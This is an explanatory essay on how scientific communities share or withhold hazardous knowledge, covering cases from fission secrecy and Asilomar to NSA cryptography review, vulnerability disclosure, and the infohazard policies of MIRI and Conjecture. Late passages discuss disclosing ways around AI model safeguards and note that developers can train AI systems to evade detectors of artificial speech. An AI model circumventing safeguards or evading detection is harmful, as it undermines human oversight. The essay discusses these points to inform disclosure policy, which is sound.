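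The crisis came after the bird flu H5N1 reached Indonesia. The country reported its first human case in 2005 and soon had about five new cases a month, with a fatality rate then thought to exceed 80%. Indonesia had contributed viruses since the 1960s, but it couldn't buy vaccines because rich countries had already ordered the entire supply. Its health minister learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain to which Indonesia had no rights. Foreign scientists had also presented research on Indonesian viruses without permission. In January 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples.

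The network had relied on its members expecting that sharing would benefit everyone, and Indonesia no longer believed it would. By withdrawing, Indonesia broke the old norm, but it also punished the countries and laboratories that it thought had broken the norm first. In the models, a member who withholds in return can restore cooperation or start a feud. In this case, the threat to global health was serious enough that governments negotiated, but the negotiations concluded only in 2011, after another influenza pandemic had made the risk more vivid.

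### What the influenza network wrote into contracts

The resulting Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework replaced informal exchange of potential pandemic viruses with two standard contracts. The contract for recipients outside the network, such as vaccine manufacturers, is legally enforceable through international arbitration. Manufacturers were widely expected to meet their obligations by donating to the WHO about 10% of the vaccine they produce during a pandemic and reserving another 10% for the WHO at affordable prices. Companies that use the network must also help pay for pandemic preparedness.

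The contract for member laboratories is gentler and largely codifies their earlier practices of sharing, giving credit and inviting the scientists who collected samples to collaborate. It also states that members "should" not seek patents on the network's biological materials, and the WHO mediates disputes. Users of an associated database must promise to credit the laboratories that supplied the data and not to patent it. The scientist in Madagascar told Kapczynski that this promise had solved his problem.

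Kapczynski concludes that norms alone are unlikely to sustain cooperation under strain in a large, loosely connected group, but that norms combined with organisations and law can. One case cannot establish a general rule, and no comparable network tried to recover without contracts. The earlier network was also not purely informal, since the WHO had coordinated it throughout. The case is still informative because the scientists' own norms survived well enough for negotiators to write them down, while the relationship with governments and manufacturers, whom those norms had never effectively governed, needed new obligations.

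### Diamond dealers, Wikipedia and a horror forum

Diamond dealers also relied on reputation, traditionally selling valuable stones on trust and settling disputes through their own associations. The legal scholar Barak Richman attributed their success partly to families and religious communities, because a dealer who hoped to pass the business to his children had reason to stay honest even near retirement. Richman's *An Autopsy of Cooperation* (2017) describes how this trust had since deteriorated as the trade became more global. New dealers, new technology and changes in the market arrived in the same period, so a larger membership alone cannot explain the decline.

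Online communities provide better evidence about growth, because most members are unpaid. Wikipedia attracted huge numbers of newcomers in the mid-2000s. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker et al., 2013) found that its editors protected quality with stricter standards and software that helped them reject bad contributions quickly. These measures also drove away well-meaning newcomers, and the number of active editors declined. The written rules became harder to change, especially for newer editors. Kapczynski notes that Wikipedia now has an extraordinary array of rules and sanctions and a formal system for settling disputes.

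NoSleep, a Reddit forum for horror stories, coped better with growth. Readers there are expected to respond as if every story were true, and newcomers can easily spoil this by pointing out that a story is invented. Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016) interviewed members for *Surviving an "Eternal September"* after the forum had rapidly gained a huge number of subscribers. The members said it had survived without major trouble. The researchers credited well-coordinated moderators, a sense of community that led ordinary members to help enforce the rules, and software that caught violations. People who had left in disappointment would probably have given a different account.

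### Separating size, turnover and money

| Community | Size | Turnover | Money | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic biology | Grew | Not measured | Patents and industry funding increased | Secrecy increased, and funders later required sharing |
| Influenza network | Grew | Not measured, though several leaders served for decades | Vaccines and patents raised the stakes | A member withdrew, and contracts replaced some norms |
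| Diamond dealers | Trade became more global | New dealers entered | Always high, but the market changed | Trust deteriorated |
| Wikipedia | Grew quickly | Fewer newcomers stayed | Editors mostly unpaid | Rules hardened and active editors declined |
| NoSleep | Grew very quickly | Many newcomers arrived | Members mostly unpaid | Norms survived |

Wikipedia and NoSleep come closest to showing the effect of growth alone, since money can explain little of what happened there. Their different outcomes suggest that growth strains norms but doesn't determine the outcome. However, a surge changes the mix of members as well as their number. If a forum of 10,000 people gains 90,000 in a month and loses none, 90% of its members are new.

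The best evidence on the effect of money is Hong and Walsh's comparison of scientists with different commercial ties, because it also accounts for scientific competition. It suggests that the effect depends on the kind of tie, since industry funding and industry collaboration were associated with opposite changes in secrecy. None of these histories separates the effect of turnover from that of growth. The best evidence on turnover alone is still Duffy and Lafky's experiment with groups of four students, in which replacing members slowed the decline in cooperation.

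The norms that survived all had people or institutions upholding them. Moderators enforced them on NoSleep, the WHO settled disputes in the influenza network, and funders and journals in genetics asked for data when scientists needed something from them. Members could also see many of the breaches, such as a comment that spoiled a story or a paper that used a scientist's data without credit. When influenza scientists could not see what others were doing, as with patents, suspicion spread, though most of it was unfounded. Wikipedia also had active enforcers and visible breaches, and its standards survived, but keeping them meant losing people it needed.

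### When the norm calls for restraint

Like norms about credit, norms of openness can work despite many violations. If one geneticist in six refuses to share, colleagues can still use the data from the other five. In Pham-Kanter's survey, 83% of respondents always deposited required materials. That rate is high enough to keep a norm of openness useful, but far too low to protect a dangerous method. Breaches of openness are also easier to notice than breaches of secrecy, because a scientist who asks for data and receives nothing knows that someone has refused. They are easier to repair too, because a country that stops sending viruses, as Indonesia did, can start again.

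Commercial pressure makes people more secretive, which may look like a stronger norm of restraint, but companies can still use what they hide. Competition for scientific credit protects findings only temporarily, because scientists who keep quiet to avoid being overtaken intend to publish first. Researchers in a growing field may therefore talk less about unfinished work but release more of what they find. Influenza researchers also later had to consider restraint, in a dispute over whether to publish experiments on H5N1.

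Under one widespread norm of restraint in academic science, reviewers should not pass on what they read in unpublished manuscripts. Hong and Walsh recount a case from the late 1980s, when physicists were racing to find better superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. Paul Chu submitted two papers in which a key formula named the element ytterbium instead of yttrium. News of the discovery leaked before publication, along with the wrong formula. Chu corrected the error in the final proofs and said it had been an honest mistake, though some competitors accused him of planting it to mislead them. Others in the field said they would have understood if he had done it deliberately.

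The error made it easy to recognise a breach that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. An AI researcher could get the same effect deliberately by putting a different harmless detail in each draft she sends to colleagues, so that she could trace a leaked copy to its source. This would not help if a colleague passed on only the idea.

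## Scientists' attempts to restrain dangerous knowledge

Scientists have several times tried to hold back knowledge that could be used to kill people or weaken a country's defences. Physicists tried it with nuclear fission, biologists tried it with genetic engineering and altered viruses, and the US government asked cryptographers to do the same. These cases resemble hazardous AI findings more than recipes or gene data do, because most of the harm would have fallen on outsiders. But historians know mainly about attempts that became public, and there may be no record of any dangerous idea that a few scientists successfully kept secret.

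### Szilard's appeal for silence

The physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to build one. In 1933 he realised that if a neutron, a particle found in atomic nuclei, could make some element give off two more particles, the reaction might spread from atom to atom and release enormous energy. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, describes how Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. They also suspected he wanted money because he had patented the idea, but he had done so to control its use and had persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret.

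In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Nobody yet knew whether this splitting, called fission, released enough neutrons to keep a chain reaction going. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought it unlikely. When Szilard suggested keeping fission research secret, Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an improbable danger and Szilard by assuming the danger was real.

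On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a team in Paris. In his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled proposing that English, French and American physicists discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if uranium turned out to emit neutrons. The letter Weart describes was more tentative, suggesting that secrecy might become necessary and promising a cable if Szilard's colleagues agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy. When no cable came, the French team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their discovery that uranium emits neutrons when it splits.

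The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They finished their papers on the day German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and sent them to the journal *Physical Review* the next day. Szilard and Edward Teller then urged Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wishes and asked the journal to delay publishing them.

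At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf telegraphed a more detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, which would establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would not print them until it was clearly safe. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues recommend that AI companies do something similar by storing their findings in private, time-stamped repositories.

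The plan quickly won the support of two prominent British physicists and the editor of *Physical Review*, and a group in Washington promised to withhold future papers. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he agreed to try. Only the French still had to consent.

### Why Joliot-Curie refused

Joliot-Curie cabled in early April that he intended to publish. Weart, drawing on archives and interviews, gives several reasons for the refusal:

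- Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy.
- His team doubted that everyone would honour an unprecedented pact, which they knew only as the project of two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group.
- If others published first, the team might struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb.
- Copies circulating in four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

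An American news service made matters worse by mistakenly reporting that a Washington group had already announced the discovery of fission neutrons. The group had seen a harmless side effect, but the French concluded that the discovery was already public. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account, attributes the French refusal to a single letter in *Physical Review*, sent before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Both accounts suggest that the apparent breaches Joliot-Curie saw were by people who had not yet made any promise.

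Columbia then released its own papers. On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research.

The agreement failed even though very few people could have broken it. Weart found that only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this kind of experiment at the time, but both believed that laboratories everywhere were racing to finish it. Joliot-Curie couldn't check whether this was true. A small group can keep a secret only if its members know how small it is. Weart also thinks that a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have made the plan more credible. Szilard understood the danger better than they did, but he had neither a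 job nor a senior position from which to persuade anyone.

### Voluntary review in wartime

Szilard continued to withhold his own work and persuaded others to do the same. In February 1940 he asked *Physical Review* to delay his detailed calculations for a nuclear reactor. He also recognised that secrecy harmed young physicists more than famous ones, and suggested a special fund to supplement their salaries. The government's uranium committee did little, and at a meeting that April an admiral suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

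In June *Physical Review* published a paper by two Berkeley scientists who had produced the element neptunium from uranium. This was the first step towards plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. Several physicists were trying to restrict such work, and Szilard had just persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to withhold a paper predicting the remaining steps. The Berkeley scientists broke no promise by publishing, and they hadn't noticed that their work had anything to do with fission weapons.

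The paper drew protests from as far away as Britain and helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, win support for a system of review. He worked through the National Research Council, part of the US National Academy of Sciences. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April 1940 and Weart to about June. Journal editors sent doubtful papers on fission to a subcommittee of six, which advised whether to publish them. Breit told editors he expected withheld papers to appear eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

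The system was voluntary, but within weeks it controlled publication on fission throughout the United States. Smyth congratulated the country's scientists on their "complete cooperation". His judgement was official and came at the end of a successful war, so it may be generous, but no important breach is known. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. By the time he said this, German troops were defeating the French army, and few American physicists still doubted the danger.

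Breit's procedure also needed fewer people to cooperate than Szilard's. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal, so its editor could stop a paper even if the author had never heard of the agreement. AI researchers can post their work online without an editor, so no small group controls publication in the same way.

The review was needed only briefly. Smyth reports that most physicists soon joined war work, which cut the number of papers reaching the committee almost to zero. TIME reported during the war that *Physical Review* had so little new, non-secret research to print that it appeared monthly instead of twice a month. In 1942, however, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that fission papers had vanished from foreign journals, took their absence as a sign that the Americans were probably working on a bomb, and warned his government.

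State secrecy then replaced the scientists' own arrangement. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave a government commission power over a broad new category of information called "restricted data". Such information is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if they work privately and without government funding.

Historians disagree about how much the scientists' silence achieved. In 1940 Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use graphite, a form of carbon, to slow neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the result, but complied when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked too. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing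 Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give reasons to doubt this. They calculate that impurities in the German graphite absorbed as many neutrons as 6.6 parts per million of boron would. The corresponding figures for the American samples ranged from 1.4 to 3.4, mainly because American manufacturers had purer petroleum coke. Fermi's result would not have given the Germans purer coke, but it might have persuaded them to look for it. The secrecy therefore probably helped less than Weart thought, but it may have helped somewhat.

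### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, which then copied it. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses. Only a few laboratories could do this work, and Berg later recalled that scientists had observed the pause everywhere, as far as anyone knew.

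About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow. They agreed to resume most experiments under precautions that increased with the risk. Some experiments had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A large majority approved the restrictions, although James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now opposed them, and Joshua Lederberg worried that they would become law.

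The biologists restricted experiments but did not restrict information. Anyone could read how to join pieces of DNA, but breaking the pause required a laboratory, materials and assistants who might tell others. A rule against doing something can therefore work even when everybody knows how to do it. The AI equivalent would be a rule against certain training runs, which are easier to detect than conversations if they need a large data centre.

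The NIH issued official guidelines for recombinant DNA research in 1976. Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, treats that year as the end of biologists' freedom from government control. Scientists who broke the guidelines could lose their NIH funding, but this penalty did not affect private companies, which had no NIH funding. Congress considered extending the guidelines to industry but never passed a law to do so.

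Most companies said they would follow the guidelines anyway. But they objected to revealing trade secrets and to a ten-litre limit on bacterial cultures, which would have prevented commercial production. From 1980 the NIH let them voluntarily register projects in confidence. Companies could also reduce the burden legally. Genentech, founded in 1976, avoided the strictest precautions by building the human insulin gene chemically instead of copying it from human cells. A rival team from Harvard used natural human DNA and had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England.

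Companies had good reason to cooperate while Congress was considering a law. They also did not have to choose between safety and large profits for long, because the NIH began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s as experience suggested that most of the experiments were safe. Their behaviour is therefore only modest evidence that firms will follow a voluntary rule if it remains expensive for decades.

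### Cryptography before and after the agreement

In cryptography, the science of codes, researchers and the government disagreed about whether open publication was dangerous. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, dominated the field in the United States until the 1970s. In 1976 Martin Hellman of Stanford and his student Whitfield Diffie published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets anyone encrypt a message that only the recipient can decrypt. The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, but Hellman thought that poorly protected commercial computers threatened national security.

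In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the organisers of a conference, without mentioning his employer, to warn that papers on cryptography might violate arms export laws. Hellman had already asked the agency which topics to avoid. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), its staff refused to tell him. People cannot follow a rule if the only organisation that knows its content keeps it secret. AI companies would face the same difficulty if they asked outsiders not to publish methods that the companies could not describe. Hellman went ahead with the conference and, on legal advice, presented the work of two students himself while they stood beside him.

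The agency's director, Bobby Inman, first sought a law to restrict such research, but it had no chance in Congress. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a study group of nine people, including mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes the system they recommended:

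- Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA at the same time as they submitted them to a journal.
- The NSA would reply promptly and explain any changes it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed.
- An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
- Neither authors nor publishers had to take part or accept the advice.

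George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was the only member who opposed the plan. The government had ordered him to keep one of his inventions secret, under threat of a fine and two years in prison, and had withdrawn the order after protests. He thought a voluntary system could become the first step towards a compulsory one. He also believed that weak security in private companies was a greater danger than open research.

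### How many papers the NSA saw

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found security problems in two, according to Wallerstein. Landau, in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, gives a total of 35 for the same period, with two requests for changes. By 1988 researchers had submitted more than 500 papers. The agency would no longer give exact figures, but said it had asked for changes to a small number. At least one researcher withheld a piece of work at the agency's request.

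These figures show that many cryptographers were willing to send the NSA their papers, which is more than the agency could have expected in 1977. They are weaker evidence of how many would have accepted an objection. If the agency objected to about one paper in twenty, most authors gave up nothing by submitting. It would have been a harder test of the rule if the NSA had regularly asked young researchers to abandon their best results.

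The field was also unusually easy to organise. Wallerstein estimated that it had a few dozen researchers, most of them colleagues, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA expected growth to make the arrangement less reliable, because each new researcher increased the chance that someone would publish a major breakthrough before the agency could react. Authors already showed their manuscripts to others while the NSA was reading them. MIT, for example, routinely sent its cryptography papers to the agency and outside experts at the same time. Hellman remarked that researchers who could not publish would "give 100 talks" before submitting a paper.

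In 1986 three Israeli scientists, including Adi Shamir, applied for an American patent on a way for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret that identifies them. They spent the summer lecturing on it in Israel, Europe and the United States. In January 1987 the US Army had the Patent Office order them to keep it secret. Landau recounts that computer scientists telephoned the NSA, and that the government withdrew the order within two days. Shamir believed that the agency had helped behind the scenes. By then the NSA had more to gain from cryptographers' goodwill, which brought it hundreds of papers, than from an order to conceal an invention that had already been presented in public.

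### Why the review lost its importance

Sources disagree about how long the system lasted. Inman told Stanford Magazine that researchers used it for about a decade, until it "fell apart" because so many new uses for cryptography had appeared. But the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reports that the procedure was still in effect, that the NSA had made few requests, and that it seemed to have had no lasting chilling effect on research. Some academics may have kept submitting papers while most of the important work moved to companies and programmers who had never been part of the agreement. Neither source gives a count of submissions in the 1990s that could settle the matter.

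The government had meanwhile found a stronger tool in export controls. Diffie and Landau explain in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that it could restrict what companies exported even though it could not control what researchers published. Most American computer companies earned over half their revenue abroad and did not want to make two versions of each product, so the controls weakened security at home too. A 1992 deal gave companies quick export approval only if their products used keys no longer than 40 bits, which a personal computer could then break in about a month.

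Those controls lasted until the internet created a mass market for secure communication. Programmers in many countries could also add strong encryption to open-source software. In 2000 the government let companies export strong encryption in retail products. The law had restrained exports for decades, longer than the voluntary review restrained papers, but both weakened as more people wanted the technology and could supply it.

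The failure of this restraint was in some ways fortunate. Strong encryption now protects online commerce, and Inman later told Stanford Magazine that foreign governments had adopted it more slowly than he had feared. He said that, in hindsight, he would have been more interested in how quickly researchers could protect private and government information. A norm of secrecy can do harm by hiding something most people need for their own defence, as well as by failing to contain a hazard.

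### Bird flu, horsepox and mirror bacteria

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Indonesia had stopped sharing samples of this virus four years earlier. In December a US government advisory board recommended that journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments and that only scientists with a good reason to see those details receive them.

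In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause to about a year, and no signatory is known to have broken it. The plan to restrict the papers was less successful. Nobody had a workable system for deciding who should get the missing details. Influenza experts at a WHO meeting favoured full publication, and in March the advisory board approved revised versions of both papers, Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six. Fouchier obtained the export licence that the Dutch government required for publication, and both papers appeared in full that year.

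The pause succeeded for much the same reasons as the one in 1974. The field was small, the leaders of its main laboratories signed, and the experiments needed special facilities. The pause was also temporary, so signatories could expect to resume their work. Government funding rules later replaced it. The United States stopped funding certain experiments with influenza and coronaviruses in 2014, and in 2017 it replaced this ban with a special review of proposals.

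Scientific journals are less able to act together. In 2016 David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta revealed that they had built horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from mail-order DNA fragments that cost about $100,000. Critics feared that a full description would help someone recreate smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated. Evans argued that the work could lead to a better vaccine and that other scientists already knew such a synthesis was possible. *Science* and *Nature Communications* declined the paper. *Science* said it contained too little new biology to justify the burden of a security review. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after its committee on dangerous research decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

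Editors who judge a hazardous paper separately face the unilateralist's curse, because the author needs only one journal to accept it. If five journals each had an 80% chance of rejecting the paper and decided independently, there would still be a 67% chance that at least one would accept it. Breit's committee avoided this problem because many editors followed a single decision.

Biologists have since tried to establish a norm against creating a dangerous organism before it exists. Many of life's molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems might not recognise these bacteria, and natural predators might be unable to digest them, so the bacteria could spread through people, animals and plants.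 The group asked scientists not to create them, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless compelling evidence showed that they would be safe. Some of the group, including Adamala, had worked towards creating mirror cells.

The group estimated that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and would require a large, coordinated effort. The norm therefore has a better chance than Szilard's appeal had, because no laboratory has to give up a discovery it is about to publish, and funders can stop a project too large for one person by refusing to pay for it. But nobody has faced much temptation to break the rule, so its popularity is weak evidence that scientists would follow it if a mirror cell became cheap to make. Researchers also disagree about which work to restrict. A mirror-image ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, might help make long-lasting medicines but would also be a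 step towards a mirror bacterium.

### Telling software companies about their flaws

Computer security researchers have a norm of temporary secrecy. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells the company that makes it, allows time for a repair, often about a month, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days to repair a flaw. If they meet that deadline, the team usually waits another 30 days after the repair so that users can install it. Shevlane and Dafoe note that computer security researchers disclose much more than scientists who study pathogens or nuclear technology.

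Without the deadline, a company might ignore the report and leave its customers exposed. The deadline also gives the finder a reason to comply, because they delay publicity by only a few months and then get credit for the discovery. The influenza researchers who paused their experiments had a similar prospect of resuming, but a physicist who withheld a paper in 1940 had no idea when it would appear. The limited delay helps explain how many thousands of people, scattered across rival companies and countries, have kept the norm for decades.

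Researchers have a strong financial incentive to break the norm of reporting software flaws. They can instead sell a flaw to a broker, whose customers, often governments, want it to stay unrepaired. In 2019 the broker Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for a method of taking over an Android phone without any action by its owner. Software companies compete by paying rewards for reports, and in 2025 Apple doubled its highest standard reward to $2 million. The norm therefore survives partly because companies pay researchers to follow it. Nobody knows what proportion of serious flaws researchers sell, since buyers and sellers keep quiet.

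AI has put a different kind of strain on the norm, which works only if the people who receive reports have time to check them and make repairs. In 2025 the maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data on billions of devices, complained that people were sending them AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. Later that year they received a long list of genuine defects that a researcher had found with AI tools. Both the false and the genuine reports gave the small team far more to read than before. At the end of January 2026 they stopped paying for reports, hoping to remove the incentive for worthless ones.

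AI could also make the waiting period more dangerous. A 90-day delay is reasonable if attackers are unlikely to find the same flaw in the meantime. If thousands of people examine the same program with the same model, they are more likely to find the same flaws. Attackers can also use AI to compare the repaired program with the old version and work out what was wrong before all users have installed the repair. A shorter deadline reduces the risk that attackers will find the flaw during the wait, but it gives companies less time to repair it.

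### Which lessons carry over to AI

AI researchers have often borrowed this norm. When OpenAI delayed releasing its full GPT-2 language model in 2019, it called the policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how critics also drew on computer security to argue for openness. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published the model, and one of them contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the shorter delays usual in disclosing software flaws.

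Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the comparison is often misleading. Disclosure helps defenders if they can repair the weakness, the repair spreads easily, and attackers would probably have learned of the weakness anyway. Software flaws often meet all three conditions. The table applies these conditions to two kinds of AI finding: a way around the safeguards of a model that a company runs on its own computers, and the cheaper training method.

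| Question | Software flaw | Way around a model's safeguards | Cheaper training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can defenders repair it? | Usually, often within weeks | Partly, though attackers can try variations | No, because nothing is broken |
| Does the repair spread easily? | Often automatically | Yes, if the company runs the model itself, but not to copies that people have downloaded | There is no repair to spread |
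| Would attackers learn of it anyway? | Often | Often | Perhaps, if they have enough skill and computing power |

Giving private notice before publishing is therefore a sensible rule for many findings about safeguards. But a 90-day delay would only postpone the harm from the training method. The researcher would have to keep quiet indefinitely, without the promise of later credit that makes silence easier to accept in computer security.

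Some AI hazards exploit habits that people cannot easily change. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, and a software update cannot change that. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but using it widely could mean monitoring private calls and wrongly flagging real people. Developers with access to a detector can also train an AI system to evade it.

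Publication most helps people who can apply an idea but could not have found it themselves, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A leading AI company might discover the cheaper training method within months anyway, and a hobbyist might be unable to use it on a large scale. Publication would matter most to a developer between the two, with enough computers to train a dangerous model but no research team to improve its methods. The argument that the best laboratories will soon find something anyway does not apply to that developer.

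A norm that works in one field can cause harm in another. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He was following his field's custom of exposing weaknesses, but locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Many AI researchers trained in computer science, where openness usually makes systems safer, and they may expect the same when a finding exposes a weakness that nobody can fix.

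## What AI safety organisations have written down and what researchers accept

AI safety researchers have no equivalent of the 90-day deadline that computer security researchers give software companies. A few AI safety organisations have instead written rules for their own staff. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, announced a policy in 2018, Conjecture did so in 2022, and Anthropic described its approach in 2023.

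### MIRI's decision not to publish by default

In November 2018, MIRI's executive director announced in *2018 update our new research directions* (Soares, 2018) that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. This reversed the normal scientific practice of publishing results unless there is a reason to withhold them.

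MIRI was looking for new ways to build AI systems that people could understand and direct. Soares could not tell whether success would also make AI more capable. He thought MIRI's insights might be like interval arithmetic, which limits rounding errors by calculating an upper and a lower bound for each number but does not make computers faster. If so, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. But they might be like probability theory, which cannot itself recognise a cat in a picture but was central to discovering the methods that can. In that case, publishing them might start new lines of capabilities research. It could take years to find out which comparison was right, so Soares favoured long delays before publishing.

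Some of his reasons had little to do with hazards. He thought that MIRI's early ideas were too confused to help outsiders and that explaining them took time away from research. He also reported that MIRI's researchers had been avoiding whole lines of thought because they hadn't yet worked out whether the results would be safe to share. They said they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing they discussed would be shared outside. Under the new policy, they could discuss an idea first and assess its dangers only if they wanted to share it more widely. This suggests that secrecy towards outsiders can make people more open with each other, although the evidence comes from people who wanted the policy.

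Soares expected substantial drawbacks. He thought MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get advice from visitors and persuade donors that its work deserved support, and that other people might waste time rediscovering what MIRI already knew.

In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said MIRI's decision was useful because it would generate data about the consequences of such a step. OpenAI had already predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. But MIRI's experience has been hard to interpret. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the unpublished project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Ambitious research often fails, so this doesn't show that secrecy was to blame. Outsiders also can't tell whether criticism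 would have saved the project or ended it sooner.

Years later the policy still affected how people judged MIRI. During its 2025 fundraiser, a commenter asked for a list of its recent projects and their costs, and suggested that it could at least report the hours spent on any that were too dangerous to describe. A MIRI employee answered that it published no complete list because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one, not because it feared speeding up AI. Once an organisation is known for keeping hazardous research secret, people may assume that anything it doesn't publish is hazardous, even when it has ordinary reasons for not publishing.

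### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

Conjecture wrote its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) within a few months of its founding in March 2022 and made it binding on employees, interns and collaborators. The policy covers only information that could directly advance AI capabilities and explicitly excludes threats to the company's image. Its examples include code, techniques and theories that would speed up neural network training, as well as letting outsiders know that Conjecture uses, or is merely interested in, a published technique for faster training. In Bostrom's terms, both of these disclosures are attention hazards, because they draw others' attention to a known idea that is worth trying.

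Each project has one of three levels of secrecy:

| Level | Who may know | Who must agree before more people may know |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on a written list, some of whom may work elsewhere | To make it private, every project member and the company's infohazard coordinator |
| Private | Members of named groups, such as another safety organisation | To make it public, every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
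| Public | Anyone | Nobody, and Conjecture assumes it can never take the information back |

Conjecture's coordinator, chief executive Connor Leahy, has access to every secret and private project. Anyone can ask him to make a new project secret, and he has to justify a refusal. Any new technical project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret. Members of a secret project can propose adding someone, but the other members may object and the coordinator can veto the addition. Conjecture prefers to discuss secret and private projects aloud, because documents leave copies.

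Conjecture designed these rules mainly to prevent accidental leaks and left protection against spies to later policies, so much of its advice concerns ordinary social situations. Employees should not tell romantic partners about hazardous work, since everyone on the project would then have to trust everyone else's partner. If someone at an informal gathering mentions an idea related to a secret project, the employee should not discuss the connection but may find out how far the other person has got. This protects the secret, but the employee learns something without giving anything back, which would soon end the kind of exchange von Hippel saw among steel engineers.

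Conjecture asks staff to sign non-disclosure agreements and threatens to dismiss anyone, including senior leaders, who intentionally leaks hazardous information. It treats mistakes more leniently so that people will report them. For sharing between organisations, it relied mostly on the threat that a leaker's reputation would be "forever tarnished". It thought this was enough "at current scale" because alignment was a small field.

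Conjecture calculated that if each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, there is a 74% chance that all of them will. If each has a 95% chance, the figure falls to 21%. For 300 people, even 99% reliability would leave only about a 5% chance that nobody talked. Like the formula for the unilateralist's curse, these figures assume that people act independently. Conjecture's remedy was to share each secret with fewer people rather than expect better behaviour from everyone.

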